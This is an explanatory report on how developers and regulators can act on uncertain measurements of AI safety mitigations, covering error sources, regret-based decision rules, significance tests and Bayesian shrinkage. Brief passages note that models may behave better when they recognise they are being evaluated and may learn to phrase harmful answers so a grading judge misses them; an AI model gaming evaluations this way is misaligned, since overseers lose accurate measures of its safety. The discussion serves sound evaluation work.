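# Acting on uncertain estimates of how well an AI safety mitigation works

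## The decision and the numbers behind it

A mitigation is a measure meant to reduce the harm an AI system does, such as safety training, a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or a monitor that checks the system's behavior as it runs. Before relying on a mitigation, developers usually give the system a set of test prompts with and without it and count the harmful answers. The drop in that count is an estimate of the mitigation's effect, meaning the true reduction in harm under the conditions that matter. Those are usually the conditions of deployment, where people's messages can differ from the test prompts. The estimate can therefore be far from the true effect, but developers, and regulators who read their figures, still have to act on the estimate.

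There are four broad views of how to act on an uncertain estimate of a mitigation's effect. Some would take the estimate as it stands. Others would shrink it toward what such measures usually achieve. A third group would keep the estimate but respond less strongly because it is uncertain. The most cautious would count only on a reduction in risk that is nearly certain.

### Three decisions

The simplest decision is whether to adopt the mitigation. Almost every mitigation has drawbacks, such as extra computing time or the loss of some good answers along with the bad, and an adoption rule weighs the measured gain against them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that would make small language models less prone to failures such as deception and flattery. They ranked the methods by safety score and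 rejected any that left the model clearly worse on tests of general ability, meaning that its 95% confidence interval (the range of values the data leave plausible) lay wholly below the original model's. This rule counts a loss of ability only when it is clear, but counts a gain in safety at its measured value. Chen and colleagues point out that the top safety score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. They later checked the leading methods on tests that had not been used in the search.

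A developer who adopts a mitigation must also choose how strongly to apply it, for example by setting a filter's threshold or the share of safety examples in the training data. Applying it more strongly prevents more harm, up to a point, but also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI reports on both effects for its model GPT-6 Astra, and claims that it is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol without refusing more requests unnecessarily.

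The remaining decision is how much more use to allow because the mitigation is in place. A developer may open a model to more people, connect it to tools, or release a more capable version. Total harm is the amount of use multiplied by the average harm per use, so a developer who overestimates how well a mitigation works, and expands use accordingly, can end up with more harm than before.

In this report, "credit" means the size of effect that the decision-maker counts on after weighing the evidence. "Response" means how much she does because of that credit, whether in strength or in exposure.

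### A published estimate

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of the kind decision-makers usually have to rely on. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an update to ChatGPT's default model cut the responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65 to 80 percent across three areas of mental health. OpenAI measured the change in live use, in automated tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations per area, and in clinicians' ratings of answers.

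| Area | Cut in live use | Poor answers in automated tests | Cut according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | from 73% to 8% (a cut of 89%) | 39% (677 responses) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | from 23% to 9% (a cut of 61%) | 52% (630 responses) |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | from 50% to 3% (a cut of 94%) | 42% (507 responses) |

The shares of poor answers are derived from the compliance scores that OpenAI published. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the automated tests compared it with the previous version of GPT-5, so the columns are not directly comparable. Some of the gap between 39 and 89 percent must come from these different baselines.

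OpenAI gives the sample sizes, reports that the clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, and warns that its figures for how common such conversations are may change materially. But it gives no standard error or interval for any of the reductions. The table of scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the same update, also has none. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), lists gains in safe responses of 16 to 52 percent, again without a margin of error. Such omissions are common. Only 16 percent of 445 papers on AI benchmarks ran any statistical test, according to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

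The missing margins of error matter most for exposure. Suppose a developer took a 65 percent cut in the rate of poor answers at face value and let sensitive conversations grow 2.9-fold, expecting the number of poor answers to return to its old level. If the true cut were 39 percent, the number would end up 74 percent above that level.

### Three kinds of error

An estimate of a mitigation's effect can be wrong because of chance in the sample, because results differ between evaluations, or because all the evaluations are biased in the same direction. Each source of error needs a different remedy, and adding test prompts reduces only the first.

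Sampling error comes from chance in which prompts the testers used and which answers the model gave. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats these as separate sources of noise, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Averaging repeated answers to each prompt reduces the noise from the answers but not the noise from the choice of prompts. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), where prompts are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, even endless repetition removes only two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error).

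The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that is due to chance. For a drop in the rate of poor answers from p₁ to p₂, with n independent prompts before and n after, it is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

In OpenAI's automated test on self-harm, the rate fell from 23 to 9 percent, a drop of 14 percentage points. With 1,000 conversations, the standard error of that drop is 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 11 to 17 points. Comparing the two models conversation by conversation would usually narrow the interval, but prompts that come in families of near-copies widen it. On one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent.

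The interval of 11 to 17 points describes only one test graded in one way. Another team testing the same mitigation would write other prompts and grade the answers differently, so it could get a different result. The grader is now often a second language model, called a "judge". Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had one judge model grade the same answers under twelve wordings of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Depending on the wording, the judge called between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful.

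A before-and-after comparison removes part of this problem, since a strict judge is strict both times, but not all of it. If DeepSeek V3 is the "before" and GLM-5, another of the six models, is the "after", the reduction in Zhang's table ranges from 5.0 to 15.3 points depending on the wording. Most of the instability came from requests about copyright, where the harmful rate moved by almost 40 points. It moved by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. An evaluation of help with weapons, for example, may therefore be much steadier than the headline figure suggests.

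*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety also changed with the response format, multiple-choice or open-ended. OpenAI reported that its update brought gains of 6 and 8.5 points on the two older self-harm tests in its addendum, but 14 points on the evaluation from the blog post. The older tests measure something narrower, the absence of forbidden content, which is a fair reason for the difference, but a regulator still has three different numbers to work with. Averaging several evaluations reduces this kind of error if their quirks are unrelated.

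Shared bias survives any amount of averaging. A judge that makes mistakes is one source, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain: its errors displace the score as well as scattering it. If the judge catches a share a of the harmful answers and correctly clears a share b of the harmless ones, then

measured reduction = (a + b − 1) × true reduction.

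If a is 0.9 and b is 0.85, a true reduction of 16 points is measured as 12 in every evaluation that uses that judge. The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates before and after the mitigation. If training has taught the model to phrase harmful answers in ways the judge misses, the measured reduction will be too large instead.

Test prompts can also differ from real use in the same way across tests. OpenAI built its new mental-health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and says that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows the general problem: all the harm could come from a type of request that is common in deployment but almost absent from the test. A perfect test score therefore puts no upper limit on harm in deployment without an assumption that links the test to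 deployment. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 messages from real users, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. The comparison covers only ordinary users, and Kaur acknowledges that the test prompts may be closer to what real attackers send.

Models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, which would make the results of every evaluation too favourable. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. The addition says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence together with the findings on the model's awareness of being evaluated.

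Published error bars, when they exist, usually cover only sampling error, and often only part of it. Some developers run the same prompts repeatedly and report the spread between runs, which leaves out the uncertainty from which prompts were chosen. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is larger, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population.

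Error bars almost always leave out differences between evaluations. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, varied the judge and the wording as well as the prompts, and found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones, so a reader would have to multiply them by two or three. In a simulation on chatbot comparisons, larger samples made the intervals less trustworthy because they narrowed around one judge's verdict. At 2,000 comparisons, intervals that should have contained the right answer 95 percent of the time did so 78 percent of the time. In Messing's safety data, the choice of judge accounted for most of the missing error and wording alone for almost none, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang's result. The two studies used different prompts and models, and it seems safest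 to conclude that the size of this error in one test can't be assumed to hold in another. Even the corrected intervals leave out shared bias, and Messing says explicitly that whether the judge is right and whether the prompts cover the harm are separate questions.

### The running example

The following figures are invented, so that one set of data can serve for every rule.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
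| Average reduction in harmful answers, over four evaluations | 12 percentage points |
| Error of each evaluation (standard deviation) | 12 points |
| Standard error of the average, if the errors are independent | 6 points |
| Average effect of past mitigations | 2 points |
| Spread of past effects (standard deviation) | 4 points |
| Cost of adoption | equivalent to 4 points |
| Harm that the developer wants to remove | 10 points |
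| Strength at which the evaluators tested the mitigation | 1 |

With 400 prompts and harmful rates between 20 and 30 percent, the formula above gives a sampling error of about 3 points, so most of the 12-point error comes from differences between evaluations. Averaging k independent estimates divides the standard error by √k, so the average of the four evaluations has a standard error of 12/√4 = 6 points. This figure is too low if the evaluations share some of their errors.

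The prior is what the developer believed about the effect before seeing the evaluations, expressed as a mean and a spread. Here it comes from the record of past mitigations. Writing θ for the true effect at strength 1, and assuming a bell-shaped distribution,

θ ~ Normal(2, 4²).

About two thirds of such mitigations have effects between −2 and 6 points, and a negative effect means that the mitigation made matters worse.

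A loss function assigns a cost to each combination of a choice and a true state of the world. For adoption at strength 1 it is

loss if adopted = 4 − θ, loss if rejected = 0.

The 4 points express the mitigation's drawbacks, such as spoiled answers, on the same scale as the harm it removes. Here a point of harm let through counts as much as a point of drawbacks incurred for no benefit, but a regulator may weigh the two differently. Kaur considers a regulator who regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. That regulator should approve release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 in 100 or lower.

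Choosing the strength requires a separate loss function. The effect at strength s is assumed to be sθ, so doubling the strength doubles the reduction, though real mitigations probably level off at some point. The developer aims to remove 10 points, because removing fewer would leave harm in place and removing more would add refusals that are worse than the harm avoided. A common loss function for this goal is (10 − sθ)², which penalizes large misses in either direction disproportionately. The 4-point penalty for adopting the mitigation applies only to the yes-or-no decision.

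Regret is the loss from the choice made, compared with the best choice had the effect been known:

regret = loss of the choice made − loss of the best choice for the true θ.

If the developer adopts the mitigation and its true effect is 1 point, she has given up 4 points to gain 1, so her regret is 3. If she rejects it and the true effect is 9, her regret is 5. She also has to decide how many of the 12 measured points she is willing to count on when she lets more people use the system, which requires no further figures.

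## Taking the estimate as it stands

A developer who takes the estimate as it stands adopts the mitigation in the running example, because the measured reduction of 12 points exceeds the 4 points needed to justify it. To remove 10 points, she sets the strength at 10/12 = 0.83. When she decides how many more people may use the system, she assumes the full 12-point reduction. She ignores both the standard error of 6 points and the record of past mitigations, which reduced harm by only 2 points on average.

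Economists and statisticians have serious arguments for ignoring the margin of error. Some show that only the mean matters in certain decisions. Others compare the losses that different decision rules can lead to, and find that acting on the raw estimate keeps the largest possible loss small.

### Decisions in which only the mean matters

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon gave the name "certainty equivalence" to a property of some decisions under uncertainty: the best action is the one that would be right if every unknown quantity were sure to equal its mean. Suppose the developer knows that the mitigation removes 12 points at strength 1, but harm also rises or falls for unrelated reasons, such as a change in what people ask for. Call that unknown change u, so that the total reduction at strength s is 12s + u. With the squared loss of the running example, the expected loss is

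E[(10 − 12s − u)²] = (10 − 12s − E[u])² + Var(u).

The last term, the variance of u, doesn't depend on the strength s she picks, so she can ignore it and choose s as though u were certain to equal its mean. If that mean is zero, the best strength is 0.83, whether the typical size of u is 1 point or 20.

Theil (1957) showed in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* that, under certain conditions, the best first step in a plan covering several periods is the same whether or not the planner accounts for uncertainty. Hansen and Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, describe the shortcut this gives economists, who can solve the problem as if the future were known and then replace the unknown values with the best forecasts.

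The shortcut depends on the squared loss. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* give an example with a quantity that is almost always −1 but very rarely so large that its mean is 0. Acting on that mean leads to almost three times the loss of the best action. The proof also requires the uncertainty to be added to the outcome. Uncertainty about the effect θ is multiplied by s, so the proof does not establish that 0.83 is the right strength in the running example.

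The argument is sounder for the decision whether to adopt. There the expected loss is

E[4 − θ] = 4 − E[θ],

and the spread of θ drops out, because a pleasant surprise is worth as much as an unpleasant one of the same size costs. A mitigation with an expected effect of 12 points is worth adopting whether the standard error is 1 point or 20. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, drew this conclusion for health care. A health service that wants the most benefit from its budget should pay for the treatment with the higher expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Uncertainty matters in Claxton's account for a separate decision, which is whether to pay for more research. REF's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, a case study from Britain's assessment of university research, cites funding from NICE,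 the body that advises the National Health Service on treatments, as a sign of the approach's significance.

Both arguments concern the mean of the decision-maker's beliefs after she has weighed everything she knows. That mean equals the raw estimate only if she knew almost nothing beforehand. Someone who accepts certainty equivalence and Claxton's argument could still think 12 points is too high to act on. Defending the raw estimate itself requires an argument that doesn't rely on prior beliefs.

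### The smallest worst regret

In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski studied the "empirical success" rule, under which a planner chooses whichever treatment did better in the trial. His work builds on a theory that the statistician Abraham Wald developed from 1939. Wald judged a rule by how well it would do on average over all the samples that chance might produce. Manski still recommends this theory in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026).

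A rule has an average regret for each possible true effect. The largest of these averages is the rule's worst regret, and the minimax-regret rule is the one whose worst regret is smallest. Finding this rule doesn't require assigning prior probabilities to the possible effects. Manski (2019), in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, uses regret rather than the worst outcome because a planner who guards against the worst outcome will commonly ignore the trial data, whatever they are.

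The worst regret of the empirical success rule is easy to derive when errors follow a bell curve. Let Δ = θ − 4 be the true net benefit of the mitigation, and let the measured net benefit vary around Δ with standard error σ. The developer adopts if the measured figure is positive. If Δ is in fact positive, she goes wrong when the measured figure falls below zero, which happens with probability Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The mistake costs her Δ. If Δ is negative, she goes wrong by adopting, and the sum is the same with the signs reversed, so in either case

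average regret = |Δ| × Φ(−|Δ|/σ).

Her average regret is |Δ| times the probability that she chooses wrongly. It is small when |Δ| is small, because a wrong choice loses little, and when |Δ| is large, because she hardly ever chooses wrongly. It is greatest at |Δ| = 0.75σ, where she chooses wrongly 23 percent of the time and the average regret is 0.75σ × 0.227 = 0.17σ. *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice* (Ishihara and Kurisu, 2024) reports the same constant. With a standard error of 6 points, the highest average regret is about 1 point, which occurs when the true effect is 8.5 points or −0.5 points.

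No cut-off has a smaller worst-case regret than an estimated net benefit of zero. A higher cut-off would make the developer miss more good mitigations, and a lower one would make her adopt more bad ones. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher 2026), a review of this literature, the economist Aleksey Tetenov proved in 2012 that only rules with a single cut-off need to be considered in the bell-curve case.

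*Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Stoye 2009) gives exact rules for real trials, where each outcome is a success or a failure. If both groups are the same size, the minimax-regret rule is empirical success, with a coin toss to settle ties. This applies to evaluators who run equal numbers of prompts before and after a mitigation. If chance has made the groups unequal, the minimax-regret rule and empirical success can disagree. Stoye's rule, as Opocher sets it out, is to subtract one half from each group's success rate, multiply the result by the group's size, and choose the group with the larger product. Suppose that 24 of 40 answers are safe with the mitigation and 35 of 60 without it. The success rate is higher with the mitigation, at 60 percent against 58, but the product is 4 with it and 5 without it, so a developer who follows Stoye's rule rejects the mitigation.

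*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives examples in which the minimax-regret criterion conflicts with common sense. In one, the minimax-regret rule withholds a treatment even though a one-sided test would find its benefit significant (p = 0.041). The paper acknowledges that a reasonable decision-maker may want to depart from the criterion after seeing such data. The empirical success rule is therefore easiest to defend in balanced trials, where the criterion and common sense agree.

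### What a significance test costs

The conventional alternative, especially in medicine, is to keep the existing treatment unless the new one is significantly better. In a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the developer adopts the mitigation only if its measured net benefit is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. Chance would produce such a result 5 percent of the time if the true net benefit were zero. In the running example, the cut-off is 4 + 1.645 × 6 = 13.9 points. The measured 12 points fall short, so she rejects the mitigation.

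If the mitigation is worth adopting, the developer's average regret under this rule is Δ × Φ(1.645 − Δ/σ). It is greatest at Δ = 1.46σ, where it equals 1.46σ × 0.573 = 0.84σ, or about 5 points. The true effect is then 12.8 points, and the developer would reject the mitigation 57 percent of the time, losing 8.8 points each time.

| Rule | Adopt if the measured reduction exceeds | Worst regret from rejecting a good mitigation | Worst regret from adopting a bad one | Decision at 12 points |
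|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical success | 4 points | 1.0 point | 1.0 point | Adopt |
| One-sided 5% test | 13.9 points | 5.0 points | 0.05 points | Reject |

The 5 percent test nearly eliminates regret from adopting bad mitigations, which some decision-makers will want. Tetenov's version of the minimax-regret criterion gives extra weight to wrongful adoption. The formulas in Opocher's review imply that the 5 percent test is the minimax-regret rule when this weight is about 102. A developer who applies the test therefore acts as if a point lost by adopting a bad mitigation were about 102 times as serious as a point lost by rejecting a good one.

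This may be defensible when deciding whether to release a model. Kaur's regulator, who regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, holds almost exactly that view. It is much harder to defend when deciding whether to adopt a filter, because the test favors the status quo. In medicine that is usually a treatment doctors know well, but here it is a model without the filter, so the harm continues while the developer waits for significance.

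She might instead test whether the mitigation has any effect. A 12-point reduction is two standard errors above zero, so she would adopt the mitigation. But the cut-off would be 9.9 points regardless of the 4-point cost, and her worst regret would still be about 3 points.

Manski reports a similar gap for clinical trials with 145 patients in each group and a yes-or-no outcome. The worst regret is 0.01 (one more failure per hundred patients) under the empirical success rule, and 0.05 under a 5 percent test. He also gives an invented example in which one error does much more harm than the other. Patients with a deadly cancer live one year on average with the existing treatment, and a new treatment will give them either a third of a year or five years. A conventional trial has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving the new treatment and a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it. Wrongful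 approval loses two thirds of a year of life and wrongful rejection loses four years, so the worst regret is 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 years. The trial guards more strictly against the smaller loss, and the theory of testing doesn't explain why it should. Swapping the two error rates would reduce the worst regret to 0.2 years.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) repeats this objection, which Manski and Tetenov first made in 2016, and adds that standard tests are designed for choosing between only two treatments. The case against the usual thresholds does not depend on unbiased data either. In *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, Yata (2021) studied situations in which even unlimited data would not reveal the exact effect, as when a developer's test prompts differ from real use in unknown ways. He too found the minimax-regret rule less conservative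 than tests at the 1 or 5 percent level.

*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) derives a minimax-regret rule for cases where the developer can pay for another evaluation before committing herself. The rule sets two cut-offs for the first result, and she collects more data if the result falls between them. A result just short of significance might then lead to another evaluation, whereas the conventional test would have led her to reject the mitigation.

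### How officials treat estimates

Policymakers seem to lean toward taking estimates as they stand. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people at, or connected with, the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or practitioners such as the banks' operational staff. The respondents considered two hypothetical programs, cash transfers and school meals, in a place where 90 percent of children were enrolled in school. They assigned probabilities to the possible effects on enrollment, saw results from two studies, and then gave new probabilities. The results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none, chosen at random.

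Because the respondents had stated their beliefs in full, Vivalt and Coville could compute how much each should have updated under the rules of probability. The median respondent updated as though the new results were more precise than they were. If this pattern held over six studies, a typical number for a topic in development economics, respondents would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points instead of the 4.1 that correct updating would give. Their 95 percent range would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. Part of the gap in the expected effect comes from a second bias, giving more weight to good news than to bad.

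The evidence that people neglect confidence intervals is somewhat uneven. When Vivalt and Coville directly compared people who saw wide intervals with people who saw narrow ones, the difference was significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. Respondents also took some account of the intervals. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided real money among cash transfers, school meals and further research. Wide intervals cut the share for cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points, from an average of about 36. Vivalt and Coville's rough calculation, which they treat with caution, suggests the cut would have been 14.5 points if people had read the intervals correctly.

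In a follow-up, 877 online workers bid tokens for study results of varying precision, which could help them win a bonus for a correct guess. Given their stated beliefs, they should have bid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise, but they bid 22 and 17. They also bid more for a 99 percent interval than for a 95 percent interval containing the same information. When they saw sample sizes instead of intervals, their bids ranged from 26 down to 15, which is closer to what they should have been. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, likewise found that Brazilian mayors value studies with larger samples more highly. Officials may therefore care about precision but have trouble reading it from an interval.

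None of this supports acting on the raw estimate. Claxton and Manski give reasons for setting the margin of error aside in particular kinds of decision, while Vivalt and Coville's respondents misjudged it when asked what they believed.

### Prior knowledge and selection

The minimax-regret argument does not account for how likely each possible effect is. The 5 percent test's worst regret of 5 points occurs at a true effect of 12.8 points, but past mitigations averaged 2 points with a standard deviation of 4. If that record is representative, fewer than 1 mitigation in 250 has so large an effect. About 7 in 10 fall short of the 4 points needed to justify adoption, and a developer who takes estimates at face value will adopt many of these. Averaged over mitigations drawn from the record, regret is 0.66 points under the test and 0.72 under the empirical success rule, so the test does slightly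 better even though its worst regret is five times as large.

Even without outside knowledge, adjusting the raw estimate can sometimes lead to a better decision. Ishihara and Kurisu considered a planner who estimates a treatment's effect in several related groups, much as a developer might estimate a mitigation's effect on several categories of harmful request. If the effects differ moderately between groups, the planner can reduce the worst-case regret by moving each estimate toward the average of all the estimates.

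The derivation above assumed that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but an estimate chosen because it was high is more likely to be too high. Chen and colleagues selected their leading method from roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 mitigations had no effect and each estimate had a standard error of 6 points, the best-scoring mitigation would be expected to show a reduction of about 16 points. A developer who adopted it would lose 4 points, four times the supposed worst regret.

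Choosing the top scorer can still be sensible. *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments* shows that this approach, the empirical success rule, remains optimal by the minimax-regret criterion in large samples when there are many options. But it offers less protection as the number of options grows. For trials with equal groups, Manski gives an upper bound on regret that grows with the square root of ln K, where K is the number of treatments. The winner's score is also a poor guide to how much extra use to allow.

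The guarantee also doesn't cover shared bias. Opocher notes that the usual results assume the sample comes from the population the policy will apply to. This assumption fails when test prompts differ from real use.

Defenders of the raw estimate can reply that prior beliefs may be wrong or self-serving. A developer who hopes to release a product has an interest in believing her mitigations work. Suppose she claims beforehand that a mitigation reduces harm by about 10 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and the four evaluations then show an average increase in harm of 12 points, with a standard error of 6. Correct updating would still leave her expecting a reduction of almost 8 points, so she would adopt the mitigation. Under the empirical success rule, she would have to reject it.

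Vivalt and Coville's survey gives this reply some support. The policymakers expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programs. Their optimism was not clearly mistaken, because 36 real studies of cash transfers had found an average effect of 4.4 points and the policymakers' expectations were spread in much the same way, but their certainty is harder to justify. Manski adds that Bayesians have never agreed on a default prior for people who lack a credible one of their own, and that the choice of prior affects the decision.

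The reply works well against a prior that the developer has made up, but it is much weaker against a published record of past mitigations compiled by people with no stake in the result. Manski says he does not object to using a prior that the decision-maker can defend as credible.

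## Shrinking the estimate toward what similar measures achieve

Suppose outside researchers compiled the record of past mitigations in the running example, giving the developer a prior she can defend. The average reduction in that record is 2 points, while her own four evaluations show a reduction of 12. The mitigation may be far better than usual, or chance may have inflated her result, and most likely both are partly true. Shrinkage moves the estimate toward the prior mean, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. If she accepts the prior and the standard error, the rules of probability determine how far to move it.

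### The posterior mean

Let m be the mean of the prior and τ its standard deviation, and let x be the estimate and σ its standard error. Before the evaluations, the plausibility of a true effect θ was proportional to exp[−(θ − m)²/2τ²]. If the true effect is θ, the chance of seeing an estimate near x is proportional to exp[−(x − θ)²/2σ²]. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies the two. The most plausible θ is therefore the one that makes

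(θ − m)²/τ² + (x − θ)²/σ²

as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(θ − m)/τ² = (x − θ)/σ²,

and solving for θ gives

posterior mean = m + w(x − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, so its peak is also its mean. Its variance is τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²).

In the running example τ is 4 and σ is 6, so the weight w on the estimate is 16/(16 + 36) = 0.31. The developer therefore credits the mitigation with 2 + 0.31 × 10 = 5.1 points, with a remaining standard deviation of 3.3 points. Since 5.1 exceeds the 4 points needed to justify the mitigation, she still adopts it, but her expected net gain is 1.1 points instead of 8. The 37 percent chance that the true effect is below 4 points doesn't change her decision, because only the mean matters for a yes-or-no choice with these losses.

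A single evaluation has an error variance of 12² = 144, which is nine times the prior variance of 16. The prior therefore counts as much as nine evaluations that each showed 2 points, and four real evaluations get a weight of 4/(4 + 9) = 4/13. Holden Karnofsky's essay for the charity evaluator GiveWell, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), gives an everyday example. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate added ten imaginary average reviews to each beer's real ones, so that a beer with three perfect scores would not outrank one with hundreds of very good ones.

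The lower estimate leaves much less room for use to grow. Suppose that 30 percent of the system's answers to risky requests were harmful before the mitigation. If the developer expects a reduction of 12 points, to 18 percent, she can let use grow by two thirds without expecting total harm to increase. If she expects a reduction of 5.1 points, she can let it grow by only a fifth. If she lets use grow by two thirds and the true reduction is 5.1 points, total harm rises by 38 percent.

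A developer who shrinks her estimate ends up applying the mitigation more strongly. To remove 10 points with a mitigation that removes 5.1 at strength 1, she would set the strength at 10/5.1 = 1.97, more than twice the 0.83 that the raw estimate suggested. This odd result comes from treating the 5.1 points as certain, even though a higher strength also multiplies the remaining 3.3 points of uncertainty.

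### The winner's curse

Developers usually try several mitigations and keep the one that did best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an option chosen this way tends to do worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each is estimated with an error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is negative only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. On average, the best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85. For thirty options, Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about 2.

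The exaggeration is smaller when the options really differ, but it shrinks more slowly as the differences grow than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes a simulation error that had produced wrong numbers in the original paper's Figure 3. The average disappointment is still 0.85 when the options are equal, but it is 0.54, not 0.22, when the three true values lie one unit apart, and 0.21, not 0.05, when they lie two units apart.

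At a separation of one unit, the decision-maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time and still overestimates its value by more than half a standard error. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* stresses that her choice may be good even though she expects too much from it. The curse can also arise without a formal ranking. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) describes a donor who compares funding opportunities informally, and finds the same mixture of uncertainty and optimization. A developer who quietly drops the filters that tested badly is in the same position.

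Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank the options by their posterior means. A raw estimate is unbiased in the sense that, if the true effect stayed the same and evaluators repeated the test many times, the results would average out to the truth. But the developer has only one set of results and doesn't know the true effect. The posterior mean is the average true effect across all the cases in which the results would look exactly like hers. She picks the best-looking option using only those results, so the fact that she picked it adds no information about its true effect, and its posterior mean needs no further correction for selection.

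Suppose she tests ten mitigations drawn from the historical record, each with a standard error of 6 points. The highest of the ten estimates will average 13.1 points, while that mitigation's true effect and its posterior mean will both average 5.4. For the three worthless options, a correct prior has no spread, so she gives the estimates zero weight and credits the options with no effect.

Shrinkage leaves the order of the estimates unchanged when they are all equally precise, but can reverse it when they are not. A mitigation with an estimate of 8 points and a standard error of 2 gets a weight of 0.8 and a credit of 6.8 points. It should rank above the mitigation with the 12-point estimate, which gets a credit of 5.1.

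This holds only if the prior is right. In the running example, a one-point error in the prior mean changes the credit by 0.69 points, while the same error in the estimate changes it by only 0.31. The developer should therefore work at least as hard on the record of past mitigations as on her own average.

### How high to set the bar for adoption

The posterior mean implies a cut-off for adoption, which is easiest to derive in terms of net benefit (the effect minus the 4-point cost). Let m now be the average net benefit of past proposals and y the measured net benefit of the new one. The posterior mean is positive when m/τ² + y/σ² is positive, so the developer should adopt if

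y > −mσ²/τ².

If past proposals broke even on average, m is zero and the bar for measured net benefit is also zero, which is the empirical success rule. If they did more harm than good on average, m is negative and the bar rises. Past mitigations removed 2 points on average and had drawbacks equivalent to 4 points, so m is −2 and the bar is 2 × 36/16 = 4.5 points. The measured reduction must therefore exceed 4.5 + 4 = 8.5 points.

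The bar can also fall below zero. If an actual reduction in harm of only 1 point, instead of 4, made a mitigation worthwhile, the average past mitigation would have qualified. She should then adopt a new one even if the tests showed harm rising by a point, because a slightly bad result from a noisy test isn't enough to outweigh the good record of past mitigations.

| Rule | Adopt if the measured reduction exceeds | Worst regret | Average regret, if the record is representative | Decision at 12 points |
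|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical success | 4 points | 1.0 point | 0.72 points | Adopt |
| Posterior mean | 8.5 points | 2.4 points | 0.57 points | Adopt |
| One-sided 5% test | 13.9 points | 5.0 points | 0.66 points | Reject |

If the prior is right, no rule can have a lower average regret than the posterior mean's 0.57 points. However, its worst regret is more than twice that of empirical success. This occurs when a mitigation's effect is as large as 10 points and the developer rejects it because such effects are rare.

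The formula also shows when a 5 percent test would be the right rule. With this spread and standard error, the two bars coincide if past mitigations had an average effect of −0.4 points, meaning that they slightly increased harm even before counting their cost. A developer with that record would be right to require significance, but only at this standard error. If she halved it to 3 points, the Bayesian bar would fall from 1.645 standard errors above zero to about 0.82, while the test's bar would stay at 1.645.

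### Learning the prior from the mitigations themselves

A developer who has no historical record but has tested several mitigations of the same kind can estimate the prior from those results. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. It is useful to large internet companies, which run thousands of randomized comparisons, or A/B tests. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide to improving the estimate from each experiment with the results of the others.

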